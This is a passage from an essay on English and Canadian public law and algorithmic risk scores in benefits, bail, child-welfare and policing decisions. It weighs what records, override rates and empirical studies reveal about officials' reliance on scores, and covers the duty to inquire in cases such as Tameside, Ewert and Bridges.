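The first ground is often the easiest to prove. A claimant can point out that the officer ignored the payslips without showing that the score was the cause. Kazim and Tomlinson call such cases simple, and *Mehrara* was simple in this sense.

A case is more complex if it depends on whether officials rely too much on the tool. Kazim and Tomlinson imagine a system in which everyone flagged as high-risk receives an adverse decision. The court would have to work out whether the officials had stopped thinking or the flags were simply right, which could require technical evidence. Officials will rarely admit that they just followed the flag, so Kazim and Tomlinson expect data on patterns of decisions to be more revealing. But the authority must first collect that data in enough detail and publish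 it, and they think neither can be taken for granted.

### What the records could prove

Suppose an officer stops all 250 flagged claimants' benefits in a four-hour afternoon. That is an average of 58 seconds per claimant, which looks too short for a real decision if each file contains a dozen pages. But a claimant who sues needs to know how the officer handled her own file, and the average doesn't show that. The officer could have spent ten minutes on it and a few seconds on many of the others, or could have read it the day before.

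A log of her file would be much better evidence. If it showed that the officer had the file open for 40 seconds and never clicked on her documents, the court could conclude that the officer had not considered them, unless the authority could show that the officer had seen them elsewhere. A log showing that the file was open for half an hour would prove far less, because it would show only that the officer had time to consider the case, and the officer may have spent that time away from the desk.

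Override rates have the opposite weakness, because they describe many cases and the court is usually reviewing one. If officers clear 90% of the people whom a tool wrongly flags, they are evidently not just following it, but the woman may be among the other 10%. If they clear nobody, she has strong evidence of a general problem, though *Folau* suggests that she may still have to connect it to her own case. Managers could also improve the figures by telling staff to override one score in twenty, with or without a reason. Recording the reason for each override would make that harder to hide.

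A saved copy of the screen would show what the officer could see when deciding. It could show that the software displayed "high risk" in red at the top, put the payslips three clicks away, and had already selected "stop payment". In *Carrascalao*, the paper file gave the judges much of this kind of information, because they knew exactly which pages the minister had received. Software changes, so an authority that saves nothing may be unable to reconstruct the screen a year later. Even a perfect copy, however, would not show whether the officer read anything beyond the red label.

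The most useful evidence would be a saved copy of the officer's screen, a log of the documents the officer opened, and reasons that deal with the claimant's main points. An officer could still click on every document without reading it, but these records would make it much easier for a court to tell an honest mistake from an automatic approval. Keeping them for every small request for information would be expensive and put staff under close surveillance. The case for keeping them is strongest where the authority stops a benefit, refuses a visa or keeps someone in custody.

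Courts could encourage authorities to keep such records without questioning officials about their thoughts. In *Chetcuti*, the judges were more willing to rule against the minister because the government had failed to call the liaison officer. Courts could likewise be more willing to rule against an authority that routinely deletes the only record of what its officials saw, knowing that its decisions may end up in court. Justice Battista criticised the Canadian department's deletions but drew no conclusion against it. He didn't need to, because Mehrara had already won on the reasons.

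## What officials do when they are shown a score

Records can show that an officer opened a claimant's documents, but an officer who reads everything may still trust a wrong score or dismiss a right one. The legal tests for delegation, fettered discretion and rubber-stamping assume that an official who is free to correct a score can tell when it is wrong. Researchers have studied this with judges, child welfare workers, police officers and civil servants. In most of the field studies, officials changed few decisions because of a score. This is reassuring only if the scores were poor, since officials should follow a good score when it improves on their own judgment.

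### Caseworkers who explained the score away

In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings covering 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a tool that gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years, and had randomly chosen which teams could see the score. Scores below 9 meant a risk of less than 5%, and a score of 20 meant 35%. Teams with access discussed the family's history and the new report, and looked at the score only after reaching a view.

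If the score matched the team's own view of the case, the team moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question such a score. Middling scores were little use to caseworkers, who had to decide whether to investigate. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the predicted removal rate at each score, so the teams could have chosen a cut-off, but nobody discussed those percentages.

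Caseworkers paid most attention to scores that contradicted their own judgment, and they mostly responded by looking for faults in the tool. Some of their reasons were good. The tool used old records and not the new report, so it could not account for an injury a child had just suffered. Other reasons were guesses by people who had received three hours of training and often did not know which records the tool used. The researchers found only two cases in which a team changed its decision after seeing a score. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team had planned to take no action but then decided that someone should look into the case.

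Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their margin of error doesn't rule out a large one. The odds of an investigation could still have been about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The transcripts are better evidence of how the teams reasoned, though they come from one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

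### Bail decisions in Dane County

A randomised trial can show what a team would have decided without the score, which transcripts cannot. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula adapted to the county turns the scores into a recommendation. Arnold Ventures, a foundation, funded the PSA's development. Imai and colleagues explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) that a court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judicial officer saw the assessment. The judicial officer also had other information about each case and could ignore the recommendation.

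*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results of the trial, which covered cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, judges released 45% on a signature when they saw the assessment and 58% when they did not. An increase in bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. New criminal activity did not measurably differ, occurring in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% without it, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

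Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. People with high scores were only slightly more likely to miss court than people with low ones, so the scores carried little information. They also estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If that is right, even a perfect score could have prevented few crimes. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a separate trial of the PSA in Utah and develops a score that accounts for what would happen under each possible decision.

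*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data from 1,891 Dane County cases and finds that the recommendation had little influence on the judge. The judge went against it in 30.1% of cases without having seen it, and in 24.5% after seeing it. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, from about 70%, but did not reduce the judge's mistakes.

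The judge was largely right to resist the recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following all of them would have produced more errors, in particular by demanding cash from more people who would have behaved well without it. But the result may not apply to other courts. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigned cases from the trial to simulated judges to show that the measured effect of a score can depend on how judges respond to it.

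### Small effects, with exceptions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on judges and risk scores and conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing. They find that judges often override the scores and show little sign of relying on them too much. In one study of sentencing in Virginia, the tool's influence shrank over time.

Studies of child protection have larger samples. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county whose software could display a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. When the score was available, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and handled more of the others with a less intrusive assessment. There was no such effect for high-risk reports, and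 the changes faded with time. Vaithianathan belongs to the research centre that helped build the Douglas County tool, which makes these modest findings more credible because they hardly favour such tools.

In Northampton County, the pattern was almost the reverse. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, but changed little for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The effect of a score evidently depends on more than the type of decision, so a result from one county does not reliably predict the result in another.

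### Following a wrong score

Automation bias can lead people to act on bad advice or to overlook a problem the machine did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of both, and finds that the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. In one experiment it describes, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, and they were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra effort. A benefits office creates such effort if its officers need a manager's approval to cancel a request.

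How much automation bias an experiment finds depends heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and had an incentive to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs.

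The best natural test of how officials respond to wrong scores comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county began showing its call screeners a risk score in 2016 and later discovered that a glitch had miscalculated some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the glitch to study the screeners' decisions. In a follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could do this without knowing about the glitch because they had other information about the family. Many of the errors were small, so this does not show that screeners would have caught every serious one. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later study of the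 same hotline, found no evidence that experienced screeners were better at compensating for the errors, so an authority cannot assume that senior staff will catch errors that junior staff miss.

Advice from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seems harder to resist. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food assistance. The caseworkers worked for nonprofit organisations and helped people apply, but did not decide claims. A control group of 31 answered without help and got 49% right. The others saw chatbot suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made right or wrong. On the easier questions, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct answers from 75% without help to about 30%.

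The caseworkers also could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is practically zero. Unlike the Douglas County teams, the caseworkers saw the suggestion together with the question, before forming their own view. That may explain part of the difference, though the tasks differed in many other ways.

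A much larger trial covered public officials but did not test this weakness. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomised 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, some of whom got a language-model assistant called JudgeGPT. When a typical share of a district's judges had both the assistant and training tailored to it, the district's courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The tailored training also steered judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. Appeal rates are only a rough guide to quality, because a judge and both parties may all miss the same mistake.

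Officials may also follow a score to protect themselves. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges saw recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to the recommendation reducing the blame judges would take for mistakes. If so, teaching officials how a model works will not be enough, since they may understand it and still follow the score to avoid blame. In Douglas County, one team likewise worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score".

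### Ignoring a right score

Warnings about automation bias can worsen the opposite mistake, which is rejecting correct advice. In the Los Angeles experiment, even caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 22% for people working unaided. They could have scored 100% by copying the chatbot's answers. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Once the chatbot is about 80% accurate, making it more accurate improves caseworkers' answers less and less.

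Judges can be bad at choosing when to override an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in a sample of only 62, the better judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. Both groups used information that the algorithm lacked, as the law intends, but only the better judges used it well.

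These findings differ from those in Dane County, where the judge did better than the recommendation, but the tools, courts and methods were also different. Whether an official should defer more or less depends on how good the tool is compared with that official, which the official usually has no way of finding out.

### Overriding unevenly between groups

An official who doubts scores more for some groups than for others can treat people unfairly, even if the official is right to doubt scores in general. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They ran three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants. In the first, members of the public saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants did not automatically follow the prediction, and they treated one from an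 algorithm much like one from a human expert.

The second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from a person or a machine. Someone who checked only how often participants followed the advice could have missed the difference in how they treated teachers.

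Selective adherence did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants and took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In that scandal, authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, and this alertness may not last.

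Officials may have a more general habit of following advice they already agree with. In a later experiment, reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers followed a mock predictive policing system when it agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not make them trust it more. Sound intuition protects people from a faulty tool, but a fair tool will do little to correct prejudiced intuition.

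Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in Virginia tended to depart from the sentencing tool's advice toward longer sentences for black defendants. Such a gap justifies investigation but doesn't prove prejudice, because the judges may have known something relevant that the researchers did not. In Allegheny County, screeners sent reports about black and white children for investigation at different rates even when the scores were the same. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* attributes this gap to other features of the cases, including how often the glitch affected them.

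### What an override rate can show

The number of overrides is not enough to tell whether officials are doing their job, as the example of the thousand claimants shows. The looser cut-off flags 250 people, 70 of them overpaid. Suppose the authority treats each flag as a suggestion to stop the benefit, so clearing someone counts as an override. Three offices each handle a set of 250 such claimants, half of them born abroad. Each office clears 180 people and stops 70 benefits.

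| | Careful office | Random office | Biased office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly paid and cleared | 180 | 130 | 150 |
| Correctly paid but stopped | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Overpaid and stopped | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Overpaid but cleared | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Override rate | 72% | 72% | 72% |

The careful office gets every case right, while the random office does no better than chance. The biased office clears 120 of the 125 people born in the country but only 60 of the 125 born abroad, and all 30 people who wrongly lose their benefit were born abroad. An auditor who saw only the 72% figure would rate all three offices the same.

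There is also no correct override rate to aim for. Under the stricter cut-off, careful officers would override only 47% of the flags (45 of 95). If an office's rate fell from 72% to 47%, its officers might have stopped considering the flags carefully, or someone might have changed the cut-off.

The same problem appears in real data from the Los Angeles caseworkers. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in this rate between good and bad chatbots. Overriding 30% of suggestions is too little for the worst chatbot, which was wrong on 47% of the questions, and too much for one that is never wrong.

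An override rate also does not measure influence. The Dane County judge's decisions matched most of the recommendations that the judge had not been shown. To find out what a score adds, an authority needs to compare decisions made with it and without it. A score can also improve decisions that do not follow it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 families in which some teams of child protection workers could consult a score. Child injuries fell by 29%. The workers looked more closely at other information that the tool had highlighted, and aimed investigations at children in greater danger, whatever their predicted risk. An auditor counting overrides would have recorded some of those good decisions as disagreement.

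To tell the three benefit offices apart, someone would have to recheck a random sample of the flags that officers followed and the flags they overrode, and compare the mistakes across groups. The sample should also include people the tool never flagged, because the 30 overpaid claimants it missed do not appear in an override rate. A benefits authority can do this because it can usually work out later whether a payment was correct. This is harder for bail, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the judge was right to keep that person there. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this by using the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release people others would jail.

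### Does a human check justify the tool?

Many governments treat the official's final say as the safeguard that makes a scoring tool acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight, 20 of which restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring oversight therefore does harm, in Green's view, because it gives a "false sense of security" about a faulty tool and lets makers and agencies shift the blame to front-line staff. Green proposes that institutions be required to justify a tool before anyone uses it.

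Later evidence supports part of this argument, but Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Allegheny's screeners resisted some wrong scores, and a tenth of the bail judges improved on the algorithm. But an authority rarely knows whether its own officials are like those judges or like the other nine-tenths. Officials can also ignore a score without overseeing the tool. The Douglas County teams kept control of their decisions, but the county could not have learned from their guesses about the tool whether it worked.

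An experiment on how people judge fairness supports the concern about false security. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought it less fair for an algorithm to decide than for a human, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The experiment measured how fair the procedure seemed, not how many errors the reviewer caught. An authority could therefore win public acceptance by adding a reviewer, even if that reviewer never corrects an error.

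Defenders of human oversight can answer that Green demands too much. Officials made mistakes before they had scores, so the fair comparison is between officials with a score and the same officials without one. On that comparison, some tools do well. In Northampton County, later maltreatment reports fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities grew. Grimon and Mills found fewer injuries and, according to Haim and Vaithianathan's review, smaller racial and economic disparities. In both trials, officials kept their discretion. Requiring them to catch every wrong score would have meant giving up those gains, and some children would have been harmed as a result.

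This is a good argument for using those tools in those counties. Their measured results justify them. Keeping a person in charge is not enough, since Dane County did that too and gained nothing measurable. Even if decisions improve on average, a woman whose benefit an officer wrongly stopped can still ask whether anyone properly considered her case. The successful trials also concerned child protection, where workers had a good deal of other information about each family. A council that buys a fraud score for housing benefit would need its own evidence that officers make better decisions with it.

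## What the authority must find out about the tool

English law requires an authority to know enough before it uses a power, which lawyers call the duty to inquire. The law does not require the authority to run a trial before it buys a score. An authority can breach the duty even if it has kept the decision for itself, allowed exceptions to its cut-off and had officers read every file. Cherwell's audit committee, for instance, approved the council's risk bands based on a report that gave no error rate. Judges have often said how far an authority must look into the facts of a case, but much less often how far it must look into a tool that somebody else built.

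### Tameside and its limit

The modern form of the duty comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976). The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools, which admit pupils of all abilities. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which left it little time to select pupils for the coming year. The Secretary of State could overrule a council only if it was acting unreasonably. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so he doubted that the council could select pupils in time, and he ordered it to return to the agreed scheme.

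The House of Lords held that the order was unlawful. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself "the right question" and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, which is harder to show than that the selection might be unsatisfactory. To answer it, the minister needed to know whether the council could manage without the teachers, but he had not found out.

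The duty to inquire can require little, as *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014) shows. After archaeologists found Richard III's skeleton in Leicester, the Plantagenet Alliance, which represented descendants of his relatives, argued that the Ministry of Justice should have inquired more widely before letting Leicester Cathedral rebury him. The High Court disagreed. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Richard III* (2014), the judges thought further inquiries would have turned up nothing significant. The minister already knew that only Leicester and York were serious contenders for the reburial, and that the king could have no close living relatives.

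The court also set out the limits of the duty. An authority need only take reasonable steps, and it decides for itself how far to go. A judge who thinks more inquiries would have been sensible can intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. The missing information must be so central that the decision was irrational without it. The wider an authority's discretion, however, the more important it is for the authority to have all the relevant material, which helps claimants.

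The Court of Appeal applied this limit in *Balajigari & Ors v SSHD* (2019). The Home Office had inferred that some migrants were dishonest because the earnings they declared to it did not match their tax returns, and had refused to let them settle. The court held that it was not irrational for the Home Office to decide without asking the tax authority what action it had taken over the mismatch. But fairness required the Home Office to warn applicants before refusing them, and they could then supply that information themselves. This reasoning does not apply well to a risk score, because a claimant who can produce her payslips still cannot tell the council how often its software is wrong.

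*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (Tomlinson, Meers and Somers-Joce, 2023) lists several cases that claimants have won, including *Dawes* (2021). Birmingham City Council had decided to compulsorily purchase a woman's property without inspecting the inside or requiring documents that would show whether anyone lived there. The court held that no rational authority could have thought it knew enough. The missing facts were central to the decision, and the council could have obtained them without much trouble. The same may well be true of a scoring tool's error rate, because it determines how much weight a flag deserves and a buyer can ask for it before signing the contract.

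### Huq's two questions about a tool

Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a post on the UK Constitutional Law Association's blog, that the duty to inquire covers the AI system as well as the individual case. Even where the UK's safeguards for automated decisions do not apply, the authority remains legally responsible for the decision. A court can therefore ask whether the official had a sufficient basis for relying on the output. If the output materially influenced the decision, the authority needed to know facts about the system. How much it needed to know depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system.

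The authority must find out whether the tool measures what the statute requires the authority to decide (suitability), and how often the tool is wrong and for whom (reliability). These questions correspond roughly to Lord Diplock's "right question" and "relevant information".

Huq uses homelessness as an example, and a hypothetical tool shows what the two parts would involve there. In England, a council generally has to secure housing for homeless people only if they have a priority need, and one ground for this is being "vulnerable". In *Hotak* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that councils must judge vulnerability by comparing the applicant with an ordinary person who has been made homeless. Councils had been comparing applicants with people who were already homeless, which made it harder to qualify because illness and addiction are common in that group.

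Suppose a council buys a tool that scores applicants for vulnerability, and the maker trained it on councils' decisions from 2005 to 2014. The tool might predict those decisions almost perfectly and still be unsuitable, because officers made them using a test that the Supreme Court has since rejected. Checking the scores against the old decisions would not reveal the problem, so the council has to ask the maker what outcome the model was trained to predict and compare the answer with the current law.

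Now suppose the maker retrains the tool on sound decisions, and the council tries it on 400 applicants. A careful reassessment finds that 100 of them are vulnerable, and the tool has identified 80 of those. But 25 of the 100 have hardly any medical records, perhaps because they arrived in the country recently or avoid doctors. The tool misses 15 of these 25 people (60%) and only five of the other 75 (7%). If the council knew the figure for each group, it could tell officers to disregard a low score whenever an applicant has few medical records. With only the overall figure, it might tell officers to trust low scores, and they would turn away the people the tool has the least information about.

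### When a good prediction is a bad reason

Even a tool that predicts the right thing may rely on facts that an official should not consider, a problem the legal scholar Rebecca Williams discusses in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*. Public law requires officials to consider only relevant matters, and people usually call a fact relevant because they think it helps cause or explain the outcome. But a machine-learning model uses any fact that correlates with the outcome, whatever the reason.

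Williams's example is HP Sauce, which a marketing company found to be the top brand among people who voted for Brexit. It is hard to imagine a public decision in which someone's vote should matter. But even if it did matter, most people would say that an authority should not consider whether the person buys HP Sauce, although a model that used such purchases might well predict votes better than an official could.

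Whether a fraud score may take postcodes into account probably depends on what the authority does with the prediction. If claims from certain postcodes have often contained mistakes, a council may have a defensible reason to check more of them, provided that postcode does not stand in for ethnicity. The check will then establish the facts. But a postcode is no reason to conclude that a particular claimant was overpaid. The score could therefore be suitable for choosing which claims to check but not as evidence when an officer decides whether to stop a benefit. A council that does not know what goes into the score cannot give its officers sensible instructions on how to use it.

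Williams also points out that reliability can be measured in several ways, and that these measures can conflict, as they did for the two cut-offs in the example of the thousand claimants. In cancer screening, missing a tumour may be worse than raising a false alarm. If an authority asks the maker only how accurate the tool is, it will not learn which kinds of mistake the tool makes. Williams expects that courts will have to work out which measure suits which power, because existing law does not settle it.

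A figure from elsewhere may also be a poor guide to how a tool will perform locally. The Guardian's *Nearly 1/2 councils in UK use algorithms to help make claims decisions* (2020) reported that one council admitted an algorithm was only 26% accurate in some instances. The company behind it said that people often entered information wrongly. Even if that is true, people will keep making mistakes, so a council needs to know how the tool performs on the forms it receives, including those with mistakes.

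### Would a stricter standard change anything?

In the 2025 edition of *Administrative Law*, a standard textbook in England, Paul Craig argues that the duty to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. As Huq reports, Craig questions whether it is enough for courts to intervene only when no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with its inquiries. He proposes more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that courts can keep the existing standard, because what a rational authority needs to know depends on the circumstances, and an authority that relies heavily on a tool needs to know more about it.

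The two views give the same result if an authority asked nothing about a tool it relied on heavily, but they differ if it asked too little. Suppose a council obtained three-year-old figures from another council, with no breakdown by group. Under the existing standard, a judge who would have wanted a local test must still rule for the council if some reasonable council would have been satisfied with those figures. A judge applying a stricter standard could hold that the council should have carried out the test.

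Huq's view that the existing standard is flexible has some support. Tomlinson and colleagues note that, as the Supreme Court has recognised, judges apply it more or less strictly depending on the context. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, reports a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary sometimes has a heavier duty of inquiry than previously thought when she detains migrants. But in a 2021 immigration case, Justice Lieven accepted that the duty can cover data about a whole system, yet described the test as "necessarily high" and refused to let the claim proceed.

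Human checks are a problem for Huq's argument, because a council could say that the tool's error rate was not central to its decisions when officers read each file and would notice a wrong flag. The research on officials gives little reason to believe this, since the caseworkers in Los Angeles often followed a chatbot's wrong suggestions. But a judge who asks only whether the council was irrational may accept its assumption that officers will do better. The case for Craig's stricter standard is therefore strongest where someone could lose their home or liberty through a mistake and an officer's brief check is the only safeguard.

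### A prison service that did not check

Canada's prison service used five psychological and statistical tools to assess Jeffrey Ewert, including his risk of reoffending. Ewert, who was serving sentences for murder and attempted murder, is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. According to a summary in Law Times, he argued that the tools had been developed and tested mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research confirmed they were valid for Indigenous prisoners.

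In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert because a Canadian statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. The majority held that the results of the tools counted as information. Two judges disagreed, reading the provision as a duty to keep accurate records. The court also read another section of the statute as acknowledging that Indigenous people face systemic discrimination in Canadian prisons.

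The prison service had long known about the doubts and had done nothing to resolve them. meadowlakeNOW, a local news site, quotes the court's finding that the service "fell short of what it is required to do". Nobody knew whether the tools misjudged Indigenous prisoners, and the judges did not find that they did. The service was at fault for not finding out. Ewert's constitutional claims failed, and the ruling did not give him a new risk assessment or release him.

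"All reasonable steps" is a more demanding test than the English one in *Plantagenet Alliance*, because the court judges for itself whether the steps were reasonable. Under the English test, a prison service could argue that a reasonable authority would be satisfied with tools that prisons and psychologists had used for years. That argument might succeed if nobody had raised doubts about the tools, but it would be much less convincing after years of warnings about using them on a particular group. An authority that knows of a specific gap in its information can hardly claim to be satisfied that there is none.

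### Police who could not check

In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had unlawfully used software that scanned faces in public places and raised an alert when one resembled a face on a watchlist. An officer then decided whether to approach the person. One reason for the ruling was that there was no clear guidance on where the police could use the software or whom they could put on a watchlist. The other was that the police had tried to look for bias in the software but lacked the information to do so properly.

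Williams recounts that a police officer reviewed 290 alerts from 2017 and 2018, of which only 82 were correct. That is 28%, the same share as for the looser benefit cut-off.

| | Alerts | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 34% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 18% |
| Total | 290 | 82 | 208 | 28% |

The officer attributed many of the wrong alerts for women to two people with unusually generic faces. The ethnic make-up of the correct and wrong alerts was almost identical, and the officer concluded there was no sign of bias.

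The figures could not support that conclusion, because the police immediately deleted the data of everybody who did not trigger an alert. Suppose the cameras had scanned 80,000 men and 40,000 women. The software would have wrongly flagged about 1.6 in every thousand men and 2.1 in every thousand women. If the cameras had scanned 80,000 of each, the rate for women would have been about 1.1 in every thousand, lower than the rate for men. The same alerts could therefore mean a higher error rate for either sex, depending on how many of each were scanned. Deleting the data protected the privacy of people passing by, but it left the police unable to check for bias.

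The police also did not know what data the maker had used to train the software. A witness for the maker said the data had roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but gave no further detail because the information was commercially sensitive. An independent computer scientist told the court that the police could not assess the risk of bias without a thorough evaluation of the training data.

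The legal basis was the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. They cannot delegate this duty. The court understood the company's wish for secrecy, but held that the police had to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or gender bias. It found that the police had not done all they reasonably could. As in *Ewert*, the court did not find that the tool was biased.

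The police also argued that officers reviewed each alert before anyone acted on it, but this did not persuade the court. The equality duty concerns how an authority goes about its work, so a correct result in one case does not discharge it. People also make mistakes, particularly when they identify faces. And reviewing alerts, however carefully, would not have given the force the information it needed about the software. If a claimant alleged that a council had never checked its fraud score for bias, the council would face the same answer if it argued that its officers make the final decision.

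The ruling thus makes the maker's secrecy a problem for the authority that buys the tool. The authority could demand the training data in its contract, but Williams thinks this may be commercially unrealistic. Williams prefers an independent body that could inspect the secret data and award approved systems a "kitemark", a British mark of quality. Inspection would help establish whether a tool is suitable and whether it has some kinds of bias. It would not show how the tool performs on a particular council's claimants, but the council can find that out by rechecking a sample of its own cases, without seeing any secret data.

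### What the two rulings leave open

The Canadian court applied a statute about the accuracy of prisoners' information, and the Court of Appeal applied a statute about equality. Neither ruling rests on *Tameside*, so both support Huq's argument only by analogy.

This matters when a tool is equally unreliable for everyone. Suppose a fraud score is wrong nearly three times in four, at the same rate for every age, sex and ethnic group. A claimant who relied on *Bridges* could complain that the council had never checked, but the equality duty does not cover unreliability as such. *Ewert* would fit the complaint better, but British benefit law has no equally clear rule about councils' tools. British data protection law does require personal data to be accurate, but a maker can reply that a score only estimates probability and may be a correct estimate even if the person did nothing wrong. The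 claimant would then have to rely on *Tameside*, which sets a high threshold.

The equality duty also helps claimants because it continues after the authority buys the tool. Tomlinson and colleagues argue that courts can also use *Tameside* to review an authority's failure to collect data about how its system works, though they accept that such claims may be harder to win than claims about individual decisions. A council that never records which flags turn out to be wrong might face such a claim. If it had no means of noticing the errors, it could not defend itself by saying that nobody had complained.

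### Who has to ask, and what a caseworker can know

The legal duty to find out about the tool falls on the authority as a whole. A procurement team may choose the tool for claims officers who had no part in the choice, and each group can easily assume that the other has checked it. A court need not decide which of them should have asked, because it reviews what the authority knew. But the authority still has to divide the work of checking among its staff.

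Only the authority buying the tool can do most of this checking. The *Inquiry Closure Record* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, left it to individual authorities that procure algorithms to consider whether they needed to process people's data in this way. *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* (Lepper, 2026) reported in June that the regulator was set to publish guidance for such purchases. The buyer can ask the maker what the model predicts, test the tool before signing, and refuse to buy if the answers are poor. Williams describes this as going further "upstream" and thinks courts should show authorities slightly less deference over such choices.

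A caseworker cannot do the same from her own caseload. MHCLG Digital's *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026), a blog post by a government team that worked with councils, describes homelessness officers who gather evidence, assess eligibility, decide what duties the council has and write housing plans, often with large caseloads spread across several systems. If one officer handled 40 of the 400 applicants in the invented example, about ten would be vulnerable. Two or three of those ten would have thin medical records, and the tool would miss one or two of these. Even if she noticed every miss, she could not tell whether the cause was a fault in the tool or chance.

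She could still use a short statement of what the buyer had found out:

- what outcome the score predicts, and how that differs from the legal question
- which records the tool uses, and how old they may be
- how often high and low scores are wrong at the current cut-off
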